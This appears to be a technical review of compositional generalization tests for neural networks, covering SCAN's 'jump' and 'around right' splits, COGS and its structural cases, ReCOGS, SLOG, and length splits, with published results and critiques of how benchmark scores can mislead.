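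The ordinary split may also give a learner too little evidence. Bastings and colleagues remark that nothing in training shows that "jump" is a verb like "walk", and a language in which "jump twice" is ungrammatical would fit the training commands equally well. People assume otherwise because they know other languages. Lake and Baroni therefore added some composed "jump" commands to training. The best design reached 38 percent with 8 of them and 88 percent with 32. Bastings and colleagues trained a different recurrent network, stopping when its score on a separate sample of training-type commands was highest. It reached 12.5 percent with no composed commands and 58 percent with one. The networks needed some evidence about the word, but even with it they improved gradually, whereas someone who had grasped the rule would need only one example.

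### "Around right"

Low scores on "jump" may reflect trouble with a new word rather than with combining words. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) made this point in *Rearranging the Familiar* and designed splits in which every word appears often in training. In the hardest split, training includes "walk right", "walk around left" and similar commands with every verb, but "around right" never follows a verb. The network must apply "around" to "right" in the same way as it does to "left". Loula et al. used the recurrent design that had performed best overall in the earlier experiments.

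| Phrase withheld from training | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 1,173 | 98.4% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 4,476 | 47.6% |
| any verb + "right" | 4,476 | 23.5% |
| any verb + "around right" | 4,476 | 2.5% |

The first and last rows differ in whether other verbs occur with "around right" in training. After training on "look around right" in all its combinations, the network was almost perfect on "jump around right", so one other verb is enough. The network seems to have learned "around right" as a single unit with a slot for the verb. A lookup table of such units is a good alternative explanation for the first row, and the last row is strong evidence that the network had not learned "around" and "right" as separate parts.

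The length of the answer can't explain why the network failed on "run right" in the third row, because that command requires only two actions, as many as "run left", which was in training. Length may explain some of the gap between "opposite right" and "around right", since the first requires two turns and the second four. Oddly, the network got "jump right after walk around right" correct, but for "walk around right" alone it turned left at one of the four turns.

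Even the one verb had to appear often in training. When Loula and colleagues added small numbers of "look around right" commands, accuracy on "jump around right" reached about 70 percent with 64 commands and peaked with 512. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes this kind of learning as fuzzy generalisation by similarity, which is enough for a random split.

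### Changing the network

Later researchers raised these scores in several ways. Some changed the learner but not the commands, so their results are direct evidence of whether networks can pass the original test.

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes windows of neighbouring words instead of one word after another. The network was not designed for SCAN. It scored 69 percent on "jump" and 57 percent on "around right", averaged over five runs with the best settings for each split. Choosing settings by their test scores inflates the results somewhat. With the settings that did best across all the splits, the network scored 61 and 53 percent.

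Dessì and Baroni found that the errors of the convolutional network, which scored 69 percent, were spread evenly over the words. The network could execute "jump left after walk" but left out the jump in "jump left after run". These errors do not look like those of a learner that has only about two thirds of the rules, for example "twice" but not "thrice". The network probably did better because its similarity-based guesses were better.

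Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, built more of the solution into their network's design. One part processes the words in order and selects the one that matters for the next action. A second part translates that word into an action without access to the words around it. If the first part selects "jump", the second can produce JUMP whatever else the command contains. Over 25 runs, the median score on "jump" was 91 percent and the mean was 78 percent, so the same design learned the combinations only some of the time. When the team also gave the second part information about word order, the score fell.

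The split was as hard as before, so this is real progress. But the designers knew that in SCAN a word's action doesn't depend on its neighbours, and they built this into the network. Its score shows that a network with this structure can often learn the rest. The score is weaker evidence that a network could discover the structure by itself. The network also did not improve on answers longer than any in training, where it scored 15 percent.

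Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves when such a design is guaranteed to work. The analysis starts from a correct way of breaking the task into steps, in which every input that a step receives in the test has also occurred in training. A network that gets all its training examples right will then get all the test examples right if it meets three conditions:

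1. Its own steps line up with the steps of the correct breakdown.
2. At each step, it uses different internal values for things that the breakdown distinguishes.
3. It uses no more values than the breakdown needs.

The effect of the conditions shows in a small task where the input is three binary digits and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Li's network trains on six of the eight possible inputs and is tested on the other two, 100 and 110. It combines the first two digits into one value, then combines that value with the third digit. Random noise and a penalty on large values during training push it to use fewer values, keeping only the distinctions the task requires. It got both test inputs right in all 25 runs. It got both wrong every time without the two-step structure, without the pressure towards fewer values, or without two of the training examples.

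Generalization on the "jump" split depends mainly on the third condition. Li analyses a 2019 network that, like the one by Russin and colleagues, has separate values for a word's grammatical role and its meaning. Nothing in training requires "jump" to have the same role as "run", so an ordinary network can give it a role of its own, and then "jump twice" produces a pattern that never occurred in training. A network under pressure to use as few values as possible gives all four verbs the same role. It then attends to "jump twice" exactly as it does to "run twice", and uses the word's meaning to output JUMP. The proof for SCAN also assumes that the network attends to one word at a time and that training reaches the minimum number of values, which isn't guaranteed in practice.

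Li also proves the converse, that any network which provably generalises must meet the conditions. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the proof assumes that a guarantee requires every step's test inputs to have appeared in training, and it treats the successful network as the correct breakdown. A network without a guarantee may still pass the test. Applying the conditions also requires knowing the correct breakdown in advance, which is easy for SCAN but hard for most real tasks.

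### Changing the training data

Patel and colleagues kept the networks ordinary but added more verbs to the training set. They invented commands with "swim", "clap" and other verbs, each with its own action, to go with those for "walk", "run" and "look", and removed enough of the old commands to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still occurred only by itself, and the test was the same 7,706 commands. As the number of verbs rose, the accuracy of both recurrent networks and transformers went from near zero to near perfect. With 100 verbs in training, and ten verbs instead of one that occurred only by themselves, the best transformer got 94.5 percent of 77,060 test commands right.

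Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, repeated and extended this result. When they trained a small transformer on a larger dataset with about twenty times as many basic words, its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 99.7 percent on "jump" and from 19.9 to 99.4 percent on "around right". They suggest that variety makes memorising harder, because every new verb adds many combinations to store but leaves the rules unchanged.

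Adding verbs doesn't make the split easier by its own definition, because the withheld combinations are still absent from training. But the extra verbs supply evidence that the original commands lack. With three verbs, "jump" could well be an exception. With a hundred, a learner has good reason to expect any word with a single action to combine like the others. The old low score is therefore good evidence that these networks don't learn the rule from three verbs, but not that they can't learn it.

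The added verbs helped only if they appeared in enough combinations themselves. The transformer did poorly when a tenth of the verbs appeared in 500 composed commands each and most of the rest appeared in just one. Larger transformers also did worse than smaller ones, although all were close to perfect on the random split.

A further experiment by Patel and colleagues separates learning a rule from applying it to a new word. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then trained it further on the original SCAN commands, with "jump" appearing only by itself. The transformer did very poorly on the test when this second stage could change the whole network, but almost perfectly when it could change only the numbers that represent individual words and actions. The network already contained the rules for "twice" and "around", and they worked for "jump" once training had to fit the new word to them.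 A network can therefore score near zero on the "jump" split even if it contained the rules earlier in training.

Another group of methods generates new training commands from old ones. *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) combines pairs of training examples, and *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) extracts templates with empty slots from the training commands. Patel and colleagues object that some of these methods put composed "jump" commands into training, which removes the gap that the split was meant to create. The objection holds for claims about the network. It doesn't hold for claims about the whole system, including the program that recombines examples, because that system started from the original training set. But much of the system's success is then due to the recombining program, which already assumes that words used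 in similar ways are interchangeable. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), one such method scored 82 percent on both "jump" and "around right", but under 52 percent on splits that make the test combinations as different as possible from those in training.

### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni suggested in their first SCAN paper that a network might learn to look for rules if it trained on many tasks that had similar rules. In 2023 they presented such a network, which Goodale and Mascarenhas later re-examined. Each training episode has a new grammar, which the network has to work out from 14 example phrases without any change to its weights.

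In this setup, the network practises using words in new combinations thousands of times before the test, so it has a skill that SCAN networks lacked. The test is also different, because the split assigns whole episodes to training or test. Both sets of episodes come from the same source, so this is a random split of small languages.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network, which scored 95.2 percent on 2,000 new phrases from 200 held-out episodes. They then checked what was new in those episodes. Each episode's grammar has three rules for combining words. In 178 of the 200 grammars, all three rules had the same forms as a set of three from training. Another 21 had familiar forms in a new grouping, and one had a form absent from training. The network therefore mostly had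 to attach new words to known patterns, which resembles the "jump around right" test more than the "around right" test.

When Willkomm and colleagues varied the structure, the score dropped. Accuracy on new phrases fell from 98 percent for two words to 65 percent for eight, although training included phrases of both lengths. The transformer could apply each of two rules correctly by itself and still fail when a phrase required one after the other. Rules whose output is a single copy of one input never occurred in training, and the transformer scored zero on them. This is in line with Goodale and Mascarenhas's finding that the 2023 network could not learn to repeat a disc just once. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the transformer recombines familiar patterns and does not abstract rules. The failure on two-rule chains is the best evidence for this, since the transformer could apply both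 rules separately.

### Pretrained models

Small standard transformers still fail when they train only on the original commands. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a two-layer transformer scored zero on the "jump" split throughout training, under four schedules for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Similar networks do better when the training set includes extra verbs, so this result is better read as evidence about the training set than about transformers.

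Zhou and colleagues note that large pretrained models such as Google's T5 and PaLM do substantially better on tests of compositional generalisation than networks trained from scratch. A user can also give a chatbot SCAN's rules or some worked examples in a prompt and have it interpret commands without further training. But these models' pretraining data includes phrases like "jump twice", and the SCAN commands and answers have been public for years, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can use a word it was trained on only in isolation.

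Invented words solve part of the problem. If the prompt introduces "dax" as a new action and shows its meaning only once, then "dax twice" is a new combination, though "twice" is still familiar. To withhold "around right" as well, the prompt would have to replace the modifiers with invented words whose meanings differ from those in English and in SCAN.

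## COGS: known words in new positions and new sentence structures

SCAN's commands use only a small part of English grammar, so a network that masters them may still fail on ordinary sentences. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a broader test built from English statements. The model must translate each statement into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. "A cat smiled" becomes `cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)`. The numbers are word positions counted from zero, so x1 is the cat and x2 is the smiling. The second part of the formula records that the cat is the agent, or doer, of the smiling. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly.

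Kim and Linzen drew 30,000 sentences from an artificial grammar and split them at random into 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an ordinary test. They then added 140 single words with their meanings to the training set, and 15 examples that introduce particular words for a harder test, which brought it to 24,155 examples. The harder test, called the generalization set, has 21 cases with 1,000 examples each. Each case depends on a different gap in the training data, and the same trained model is tested on all 21.

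### A lexical case and a structural case

In 18 of the 21 cases, a known word appears in a familiar sentence structure, but in a position where it never occurred in training. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalization. For example, "hedgehog" is the subject of a single training sentence and an object in the test. In the table, an asterisk marks a noun with "the", and the theme is the person or thing the action affects. The full logical form joins the parts in the order of the rows.

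| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Nouns | `*cake(x4)`, `hedgehog(x1)` | `*baby(x1)`, `*hedgehog(x4)` |
| Agent | `eat.agent(x2, x1)` | `like.agent(x2, x1)` |
| Theme | `eat.theme(x2, x4)` | `like.theme(x2, x4)` |

Many other nouns occur in both positions in training, so a model can pass by treating "hedgehog" like them. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, compare this to filling in a template. A model that had stored "someone liked something" as a template with two slots would get the answer right, just as storing "around right" with a slot for the verb was enough to handle SCAN's "jump around right".

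The other three cases require structural generalization, because the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training and only subjects in the test. The label `nmod` marks these modifiers.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Nouns | `*cake(x3)`, `*plate(x6)` | `*cake(x1)`, `*table(x4)` |
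| Next part | `eat.agent(x1, Noah)` | `cake.nmod.on(x1, x4)` |
| Next part | `eat.theme(x1, x3)` | `burn.theme(x5, x1)` |
| Last part | `cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)` | |

A model that has learned to treat "the cake on the table" as a noun phrase like any other can use it as a subject. But a model could also have learned that modifiers like "on the table" belong to the noun after the verb, a rule that fits every training sentence but fails when the modified noun is the subject. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023), an extension of COGS, reports errors that fit such a rule. Given "A cat on the mat froze", networks often produced a meaning in which the mat froze.

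The remaining two cases test productivity. Training sentences nest prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table") and clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") at most two deep, while test sentences nest them three to twelve deep.

### Scores by case

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two recurrent networks (LSTMs), one of which processes the sentence in both directions. They trained each network five times, with different random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds for the generalization set.

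| | Transformer | LSTM, one direction | LSTM, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Generalization set | 35 ± 6 | 32 ± 6 | 16 ± 8 |
| Active verb used in the passive | 99 | 48 | 45 |
| Noun: object to subject | 87 | 51 | 28 |
| Name: object to subject | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Noun: subject to object | 31 | 18 | 5 |
| Name seen only as a lone word, now a subject | 0 | 17 | 0 |
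| Modified object to modified subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nesting of clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nesting of prepositional phrases | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Scores differed widely even between cases that seem to require the same step. The transformer was correct 87 percent of the time when a common noun moved from object to subject, but only 45 percent of the time when a name did. Kim and Linzen compare this gap to the one between "jump" and "turn left" in SCAN.

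On nested sentences, the few correct answers were all at depth 3, and none was longer than the longest training answers. In 90 percent of the errors, the network ended its answer too early. Only 0.5 percent of the errors had the right structure with wrong position numbers, although Kim and Linzen had thought the networks might struggle to produce unfamiliar numbers.

### What the average hides

Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a model can score 86 percent without getting a single structural example right. Kim and Linzen raised their transformer's average from 35 to 63 percent by giving it 100 examples of each new word instead of one, but its accuracy on the three structural cases stayed at zero. Yao and Koller later fine-tuned the pretrained model T5, which averaged 83 percent, with 97 percent on the lexical cases but 0, 0 and 9 percent on the structural ones.

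Networks had almost completely solved the lexical cases and had made almost no progress on the structural ones, but averages of 35, 63 and 83 percent look like steady progress on one problem. A score of 83 percent is too low an estimate of how well a model can use a familiar noun in a new position, and far too high an estimate of how well it can handle new sentence structures.

### Seeds and training settings

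The original 35 percent also depended heavily on how Kim and Linzen trained the transformer. They used early stopping, a standard method that ends training when the model stops improving on a validation sample. Their sample contained ordinary sentences, and the networks were nearly perfect on those long before they stopped improving on the generalization set. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, and accuracy rose to 65 percent. With a constant learning rate and a few other changes, such as rescaling the numbers that represent words and positions, it reached 81 percent.

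They also found that the original setup was more sensitive to the seed than a standard deviation of 6 points would suggest. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5 percent. Increasing the model's size made the problem worse, and Kim and Linzen's largest transformer averaged 20 percent with a standard deviation of 26 points.

Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the embeddings. All three scored 100 percent on ordinary test sentences, but they scored 62, 78 and 80 percent on the generalization set. Choosing between them therefore required looking at the generalization set, which risks fitting the settings to the test. Csordás and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a separate validation set of new combinations for this purpose.

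Better training raised some of the zero scores. Kim and Linzen's transformer scored zero on sentences with "Paula" as the subject or object, a name that appeared in its training data only as a lone word. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, trained a transformer from scratch that got 98 percent of these sentences right, but it still scored zero on modified subjects. The improved transformer of Csordás and colleagues scored zero on modified subjects and on both kinds of nesting.

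### Parsers with built-in structure

Yao and Koller argued that the remaining zeros come from a general weakness of sequence-to-sequence models, which produce their answers one symbol at a time and have no built-in representation of phrases. They compared these models with parsers that predict a tree for the sentence and compute the logical form from it by fixed rules. One of these, the AM parser, scored 78 percent on modified subjects and 99 to 100 percent on nesting. Length can't explain the difference on modified subjects, because these test sentences are no longer than the training sentences.

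To check whether the logical forms were the problem, Yao and Koller replaced them with syntax trees, and then with part-of-speech tags. T5 still scored no more than 9 percent on any structural case. For the nine-word sentence "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it produced eleven tags, starting with determiner, noun and verb, the pattern of a sentence with a modified object.

For comparison, Yao and Koller tagged each word with its most frequent tag in training. This lookup table scored 92 percent on modified subjects, so the tagging version of the test requires no knowledge of sentence structure. T5's failure on it looks more like a tendency to produce familiar sequences than a lack of grammar. Two other results support this interpretation. Yao and Koller recovered the sentence structure from the internal activity of BART, another pretrained model, although BART didn't use it correctly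 in its answers. T5 also did well on structural cases when it answered questions about the sentences in English, though it struggled with a harder version of that task.

The parsers' success shows that built-in phrase structure is enough for these cases, but not that it is necessary. One sequence-to-sequence model scored 100 percent on all three after its developers used a grammar to generate extra training examples, including more deeply nested ones. According to Yao and Koller, it could then handle nesting only up to the depth in those examples.

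### The form of the answer

Many different formulas can express the same meaning, and COGS accepts only one. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) changed details of the logical forms without changing their meaning. COGS writes a position as an "x", an underscore and a number. Removing the "x" and the underscore raised a transformer's accuracy on "Paula" as an object from 62 to 81 percent.

The position numbers cause more trouble in deeply nested sentences, which are so long that their logical forms contain numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the words, without adding deeper nesting. Networks trained with 3,072 of these examples did far better on nested sentences than the best published transformer-based system. This is good evidence that much of the failure on nesting came from length and numbering.

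Modified subjects are difficult because modifiers in training always have high numbers and come after the verb's parts in the logical form, while the test requires low numbers and the opposite order. In the errors that Wu and colleagues analysed, the networks never put the modifier first. The team then tried several changes to the training examples.

| Change to some training examples | LSTM | Transformer |
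|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Move a modified object to the front of the sentence | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Also insert "um" at random places | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Add modifiers made from verbs ("A leaf painting the spaceship froze") | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same, with the label `nmod` for these modifiers | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbering scheme was the main obstacle. The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because "a leaf painting the spaceship" is a modified subject. With such sentences in training, the network has to apply a known structure to another kind of modifier, which is closer to a lexical case. Moving objects to the front or inserting "um" changes the numbering without adding modified subjects, and the networks still got about four fifths or more of the test sentences wrong.

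The revised benchmark, also called *ReCOGS*, uses random numbers instead of positions and accepts any consistent renumbering. On its sentences with modified subjects, LSTMs scored 13.4 percent and transformers 4.5 percent. Other cases became harder, because in COGS the networks could use the order of the numbers as a clue. The original format had therefore hidden some weaknesses and exaggerated others.

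### Whether the training data determine the answer

A learner who has seen modifiers only on objects might reasonably conclude that they occur only there. English has similar restrictions, allowing "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". Wu and colleagues raised this doubt about modified subjects, and it became the main argument of Jabbar and colleagues, who consider the task unfair because the training data leave the intended rule ambiguous or even count against it.

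By contrast, they consider the "Paula" case fair. Her logical form has the same shape as those of other names, which occur in training as both subjects and objects, so a learner only has to infer that Paula is a name. To test this explanation, Jabbar and colleagues ran two experiments that gave this lexical case the same kind of gap in training data as the structural one. When they gave "Paula" a logical form shaped like a verb's, accuracy with Paula as subject fell from 92 to 3 percent. When they kept her usual form but removed all names from subject position in training, accuracy fell to 22 percent.

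They also made the hard task easier by adding modified subjects to the training data, but only with the preposition "beside", so "in" and "on" still modified only objects. Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 4 to 87 percent. The network can extend a structure from one preposition to others, but the structure is no longer new because the network has seen it in training.

A pretrained T5 scored 76 percent on modified subjects in ReCOGS and zero in COGS. Networks without pretraining do poorly on both, so the high score required both pretraining and ReCOGS's new logical forms. Jabbar and colleagues recommend pretrained models for such tests because ordinary text, which these models are trained on, contains subjects with modifiers. The test then measures whether the model can translate a familiar structure into a logical form.

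People may not need to see modifiers on subjects before using them there. In a 2024 experiment, Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults a small invented language with modifiers only on objects, and the adults then put modifiers on subjects more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues argue that adults already know at least one language, so they resemble a pretrained model more than one trained from scratch.

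One way to make the task fair is to tell the learner which differences don't matter, such as whether a noun phrase is a subject or an object. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) applies this idea to all of COGS and works out which words or structures a learner must treat as equivalent in each case.

As with the added verbs in SCAN, the low score is evidence of what networks learn from this training set, but not of the limits of what they can learn. It still helps predict errors. A developer whose training data contain modifiers only on objects should expect a network trained from scratch to fail on modified subjects, even if an ideal learner could do no better.

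### SLOG

SLOG addresses some of these objections. It has 17 structural cases and no lexical ones, and its scoring ignores the order of the parts and the choice of numbers. The training set includes modified phrases on their own, such as "the cat on the table", as a hint that they are not limited to grammatical objects. The hint made little difference on subjects with a prepositional phrase, where a transformer trained from scratch scored 0 percent, T5 scored 0.8 percent, and LLaMA scored 28.9 percent.

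SLOG also helps separate the effects of depth and length. Its training sentences are nested to depths 0 to 2 and 4, and the test includes depth 3 as well as depths 5 to 12. A sentence at depth 3 is generally shorter than a similar one at depth 4, so length shouldn't cause errors at depth 3. The transformer trained from scratch still scored 0 percent at that depth on center embedding, where each clause sits inside another ("the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased").

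At depths of 5 or more, the transformer, T5 and LLaMA got nothing right when the answer was longer than any in training. When the answer was within the training lengths, they got only 29 to 46 percent right on prepositional phrases and nothing on center embedding. Li and colleagues conclude that depth matters in addition to length. The failure at depth 3 is better evidence for this than the failures on deeper sentences, because answers near the maximum length may be rare in training. Even on the ordinary test, Kim and Linzen's transformer got only 13 percent of the longer answers right.

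The AM parser averaged 70.8 percent on SLOG, well above T5's 40.6 and LLaMA's 40.1. But it scored zero on questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because the built-in structure of the version tested doesn't allow trees with crossing links, which these questions need.

### Results from 2026

Parsers have since become more accurate on SLOG. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, combined a pretrained network with hand-written rules that specify whether a word combines with what comes before or after it. The network assigns each word one of 26 types, and the rules then combine the words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

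| SLOG case | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Wei, with BERT | Wei, with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 cases | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 90.7 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Nested clauses, depth 5 to 12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| Question about an embedded clause | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 |

With BERT, the same pretrained network that the AM parser uses, Wei's parser did better on every case with a modifier in a new position or a question about a new position, and worse on all six nesting cases. This supports Wei's view that direction is what helps, although the two parsers also differ in other ways. Switching to the larger network DeBERTa helped most on nesting. Scores still varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 35 points for BERT on nested clauses. Wei designed the types to cover every structure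 in SLOG, so the 90.7 percent is evidence about the whole system, not about what a network can learn from examples alone.

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes an earlier parser that used training data to learn its rules for combining words. It averaged 67.3 percent and got 11 of the 17 cases essentially or entirely right. It scored 41.4 percent on questions with modified noun phrases. When Wei divided those 1,000 examples into ten grammatical patterns, the parser got every example right in six patterns and every example wrong in the other four, so even the average for a single case can wrongly suggest partial success on every pattern. Wei attributes the failures to a lack of questions in the training data, but SLOG's training set includes questions such as "What did Emma see?", so the cause remains unclear.

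Pretraining can also supply some of the structure that these parsers have built in. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) further trained T5 to rearrange sentences according to their grammar. Two versions of this training improved its accuracy on deep center embedding by 8 and 14 percentage points.

The T5 and LLaMA scores in these comparisons date from 2023 and are poor evidence about current chatbots. Two related tests are more recent. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 with puzzles on coloured grids. Both models handled changes in grid size or number of objects reasonably well, but did much worse on new combinations of transformations. They did better when the prompt named the transformations than when it used codes for them. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large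 Language Models* (2026) trained language models on sentences with controlled grammatical changes and found that fine-tuned models still had limited success at combining the changes they had learned.

Li and colleagues suggest that center embedding more than three levels deep may still be a fair test for pretrained models, because such sentences are very rare in natural text.

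## Length splits: longer problems than in training

A length split tests productivity by putting the longest problems in the test set. Length can mean the number of words, levels of nesting (as in COGS) or links in a path through a graph. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni counted the actions in each answer. They trained networks on all 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which take 24 to 48. Some test commands are short, such as "jump around left thrice", which has four words but takes 24 actions.

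The best network on this split got 20.8 percent of the test commands right. The design that did best across all the SCAN experiments got 13.8 percent, and nearly all its correct answers were among the shortest in the test. Its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions, which would be odd if length were the only difficulty.

The split also withholds certain phrases. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that about 80 percent of the test commands contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice". Such a phrase takes 24 actions by itself, so it never occurs in training. SCAN's grammar allows eight of these phrases, and the table shows how many test commands contain none of them.

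| Actions in the answer | Test commands | Commands made only of phrases from training |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 336 | 328 |
| 25 | 448 | 256 |
| 26 | 512 | 0 |
| 48 | 128 | 0 |
| All lengths from 24 to 48 | 3,920 | 776 |

A model that had memorized the other 94 phrases and knew how to join them could answer 776 commands, or 19.8 percent of the test, almost the best network's score. It could answer none of the commands that require 26 actions. The split therefore tests a new combination ("around" with "thrice") as well as length, and the low score doesn't show which of the two causes the failures. For this reason, Newman and colleagues added splits with more phrases of this kind in training.

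### Stopping at the right point

Lake and Baroni also tested the networks without letting them end an answer before it reached the right length. Whenever a network's top choice was to stop too early, it had to take its next-best action instead. The best network's score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent, and the other design's from 13.8 to 23.6 percent.

A long answer requires the right actions and the right stopping point. Giving the network the correct length fixes the stopping point. The 39-point gain comes from commands for which the best network could produce the right actions but stopped too early. On the remaining 40 percent of commands, it got at least one action wrong even with the right length.

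However, giving the network the correct answer length can also make counting unnecessary. The answer to "walk around left thrice" is LTURN WALK twelve times in a row, so a network that would repeat this pattern forever gets the command right if someone stops it after 24 actions. Suppose a model has stored the 94 familiar phrases and, for the eight new ones, repeats the pattern until it is stopped. With the right length, it would get the same 776 commands right as before, nearly every command in which a new phrase comes last in the answer, and a few others, for a total of 2,400 commands, or 61 percent of the test. The real network can't have worked exactly like this, because it got 22.8 percent of the 48-action commands right and the imagined model would get 12.5 percent. But the network's score of 60.2 percent is weak evidence that it could count the repetitions itself.

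Training a network to predict where its answer ends can make it worse at longer problems, even when it is given the correct length at test time. Newman and colleagues compared ordinary networks, trained with a marker at the end of each answer, with networks trained without it, and gave both kinds the correct length in the test. On SCAN's length split, the ordinary networks did up to 40 percent worse. On nested brackets in sequences ten times longer than in training, the ordinary networks scored 60 to 68 percent at choosing the right closing bracket, while those trained without the marker scored 86 to 98 percent. The ordinary networks' internal activity tracked position in the sequence, probably because predicting the end required it, and this activity became disorganised beyond the lengths used in training. In translation from German to English, leaving out the marker helped less consistently.

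### Other reasons for failure

A transformer processes all the words of an input at once, so it usually needs a signal that marks each word's position. If it learns a separate vector for each position and no training example reaches position 60, that position's vector keeps its random starting values. Experimenters can avoid this by placing short training examples at random points in a longer window.

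The best kind of position signal depends on the task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on up to 256. They tried nine ways of handling positions, including no signal, with three model sizes. On brackets with unlimited nesting, the only success was one of five runs of a medium-sized transformer without a position signal. The models could look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol when they had signals for the distance between items. A failure with one kind of signal is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

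A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before it answers. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method reads the digits in order and switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1, which takes 50 steps for 50 digits. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers did no better than chance on strings just five digits longer than in training. They then labelled the digits and trained transformers to write down the running result at each 1. Once training included strings of more than 35 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit strings.

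Experimenters should check the training score before they attribute a failure to length. In the experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, transformers scored only 50 to 59 percent on a sample of their training data for parity with eight digits. They hadn't learned the task at any length, so their failure on longer strings isn't evidence about whether transformers can extend a learned task to longer problems.

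Even a network that takes each step well can fail on long problems because errors add up. If each step goes wrong with probability $h$ and the network never recovers, the chance of getting through $K$ steps is

$$(1-h)^K$$

A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step would complete 10 steps without error about 90 percent of the time, and 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, built a network that applies the same layers repeatedly but limits how much each step can change its internal state. They tested it on the Game of Life, in which simple rules update a grid of cells at each step. It predicted 66.1 percent of grids correctly in the ordinary test and averaged 65.8 percent in harder tests, which used new patterns or asked for up to ten steps more than in training. But many Game of Life patterns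 eventually settle down, so extra steps don't always make the problem harder.

Scores on longer problems also depend on the lengths in training. Zhou and colleagues built a version of SCAN with much longer commands and always tested on commands up to twice the longest training length. A transformer trained on lengths up to 62 scored about 15 percent, and one trained on lengths up to 250 scored over 80 percent. Training for more steps can hurt or help. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that, with ordinary weight decay, performance on longer inputs peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. On COGS, by contrast, stopping training early had hidden much of what a transformer could learn.

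### Which procedures a transformer can extend

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will extend to longer inputs. They designed RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, and programs can compare positions or move to the next one but can't do other arithmetic on them, such as halving. They conjectured that a transformer will probably extend a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on the training lengths.

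Whether a transformer can copy strings longer than those in training can depend on whether symbols repeat. To copy "a c d b", a transformer that has just written "c" can find the "c" in the original and write the symbol after it, "d". This works at any length if no symbol occurs twice. In "a b a a b", the symbol "a" is followed by "b" in two places and by "a" in another, so the transformer has to keep track of its exact position. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, all different, perfectly copied strings of 50. When the strings contained only two distinct symbols, they failed to copy strings longer than those in training.

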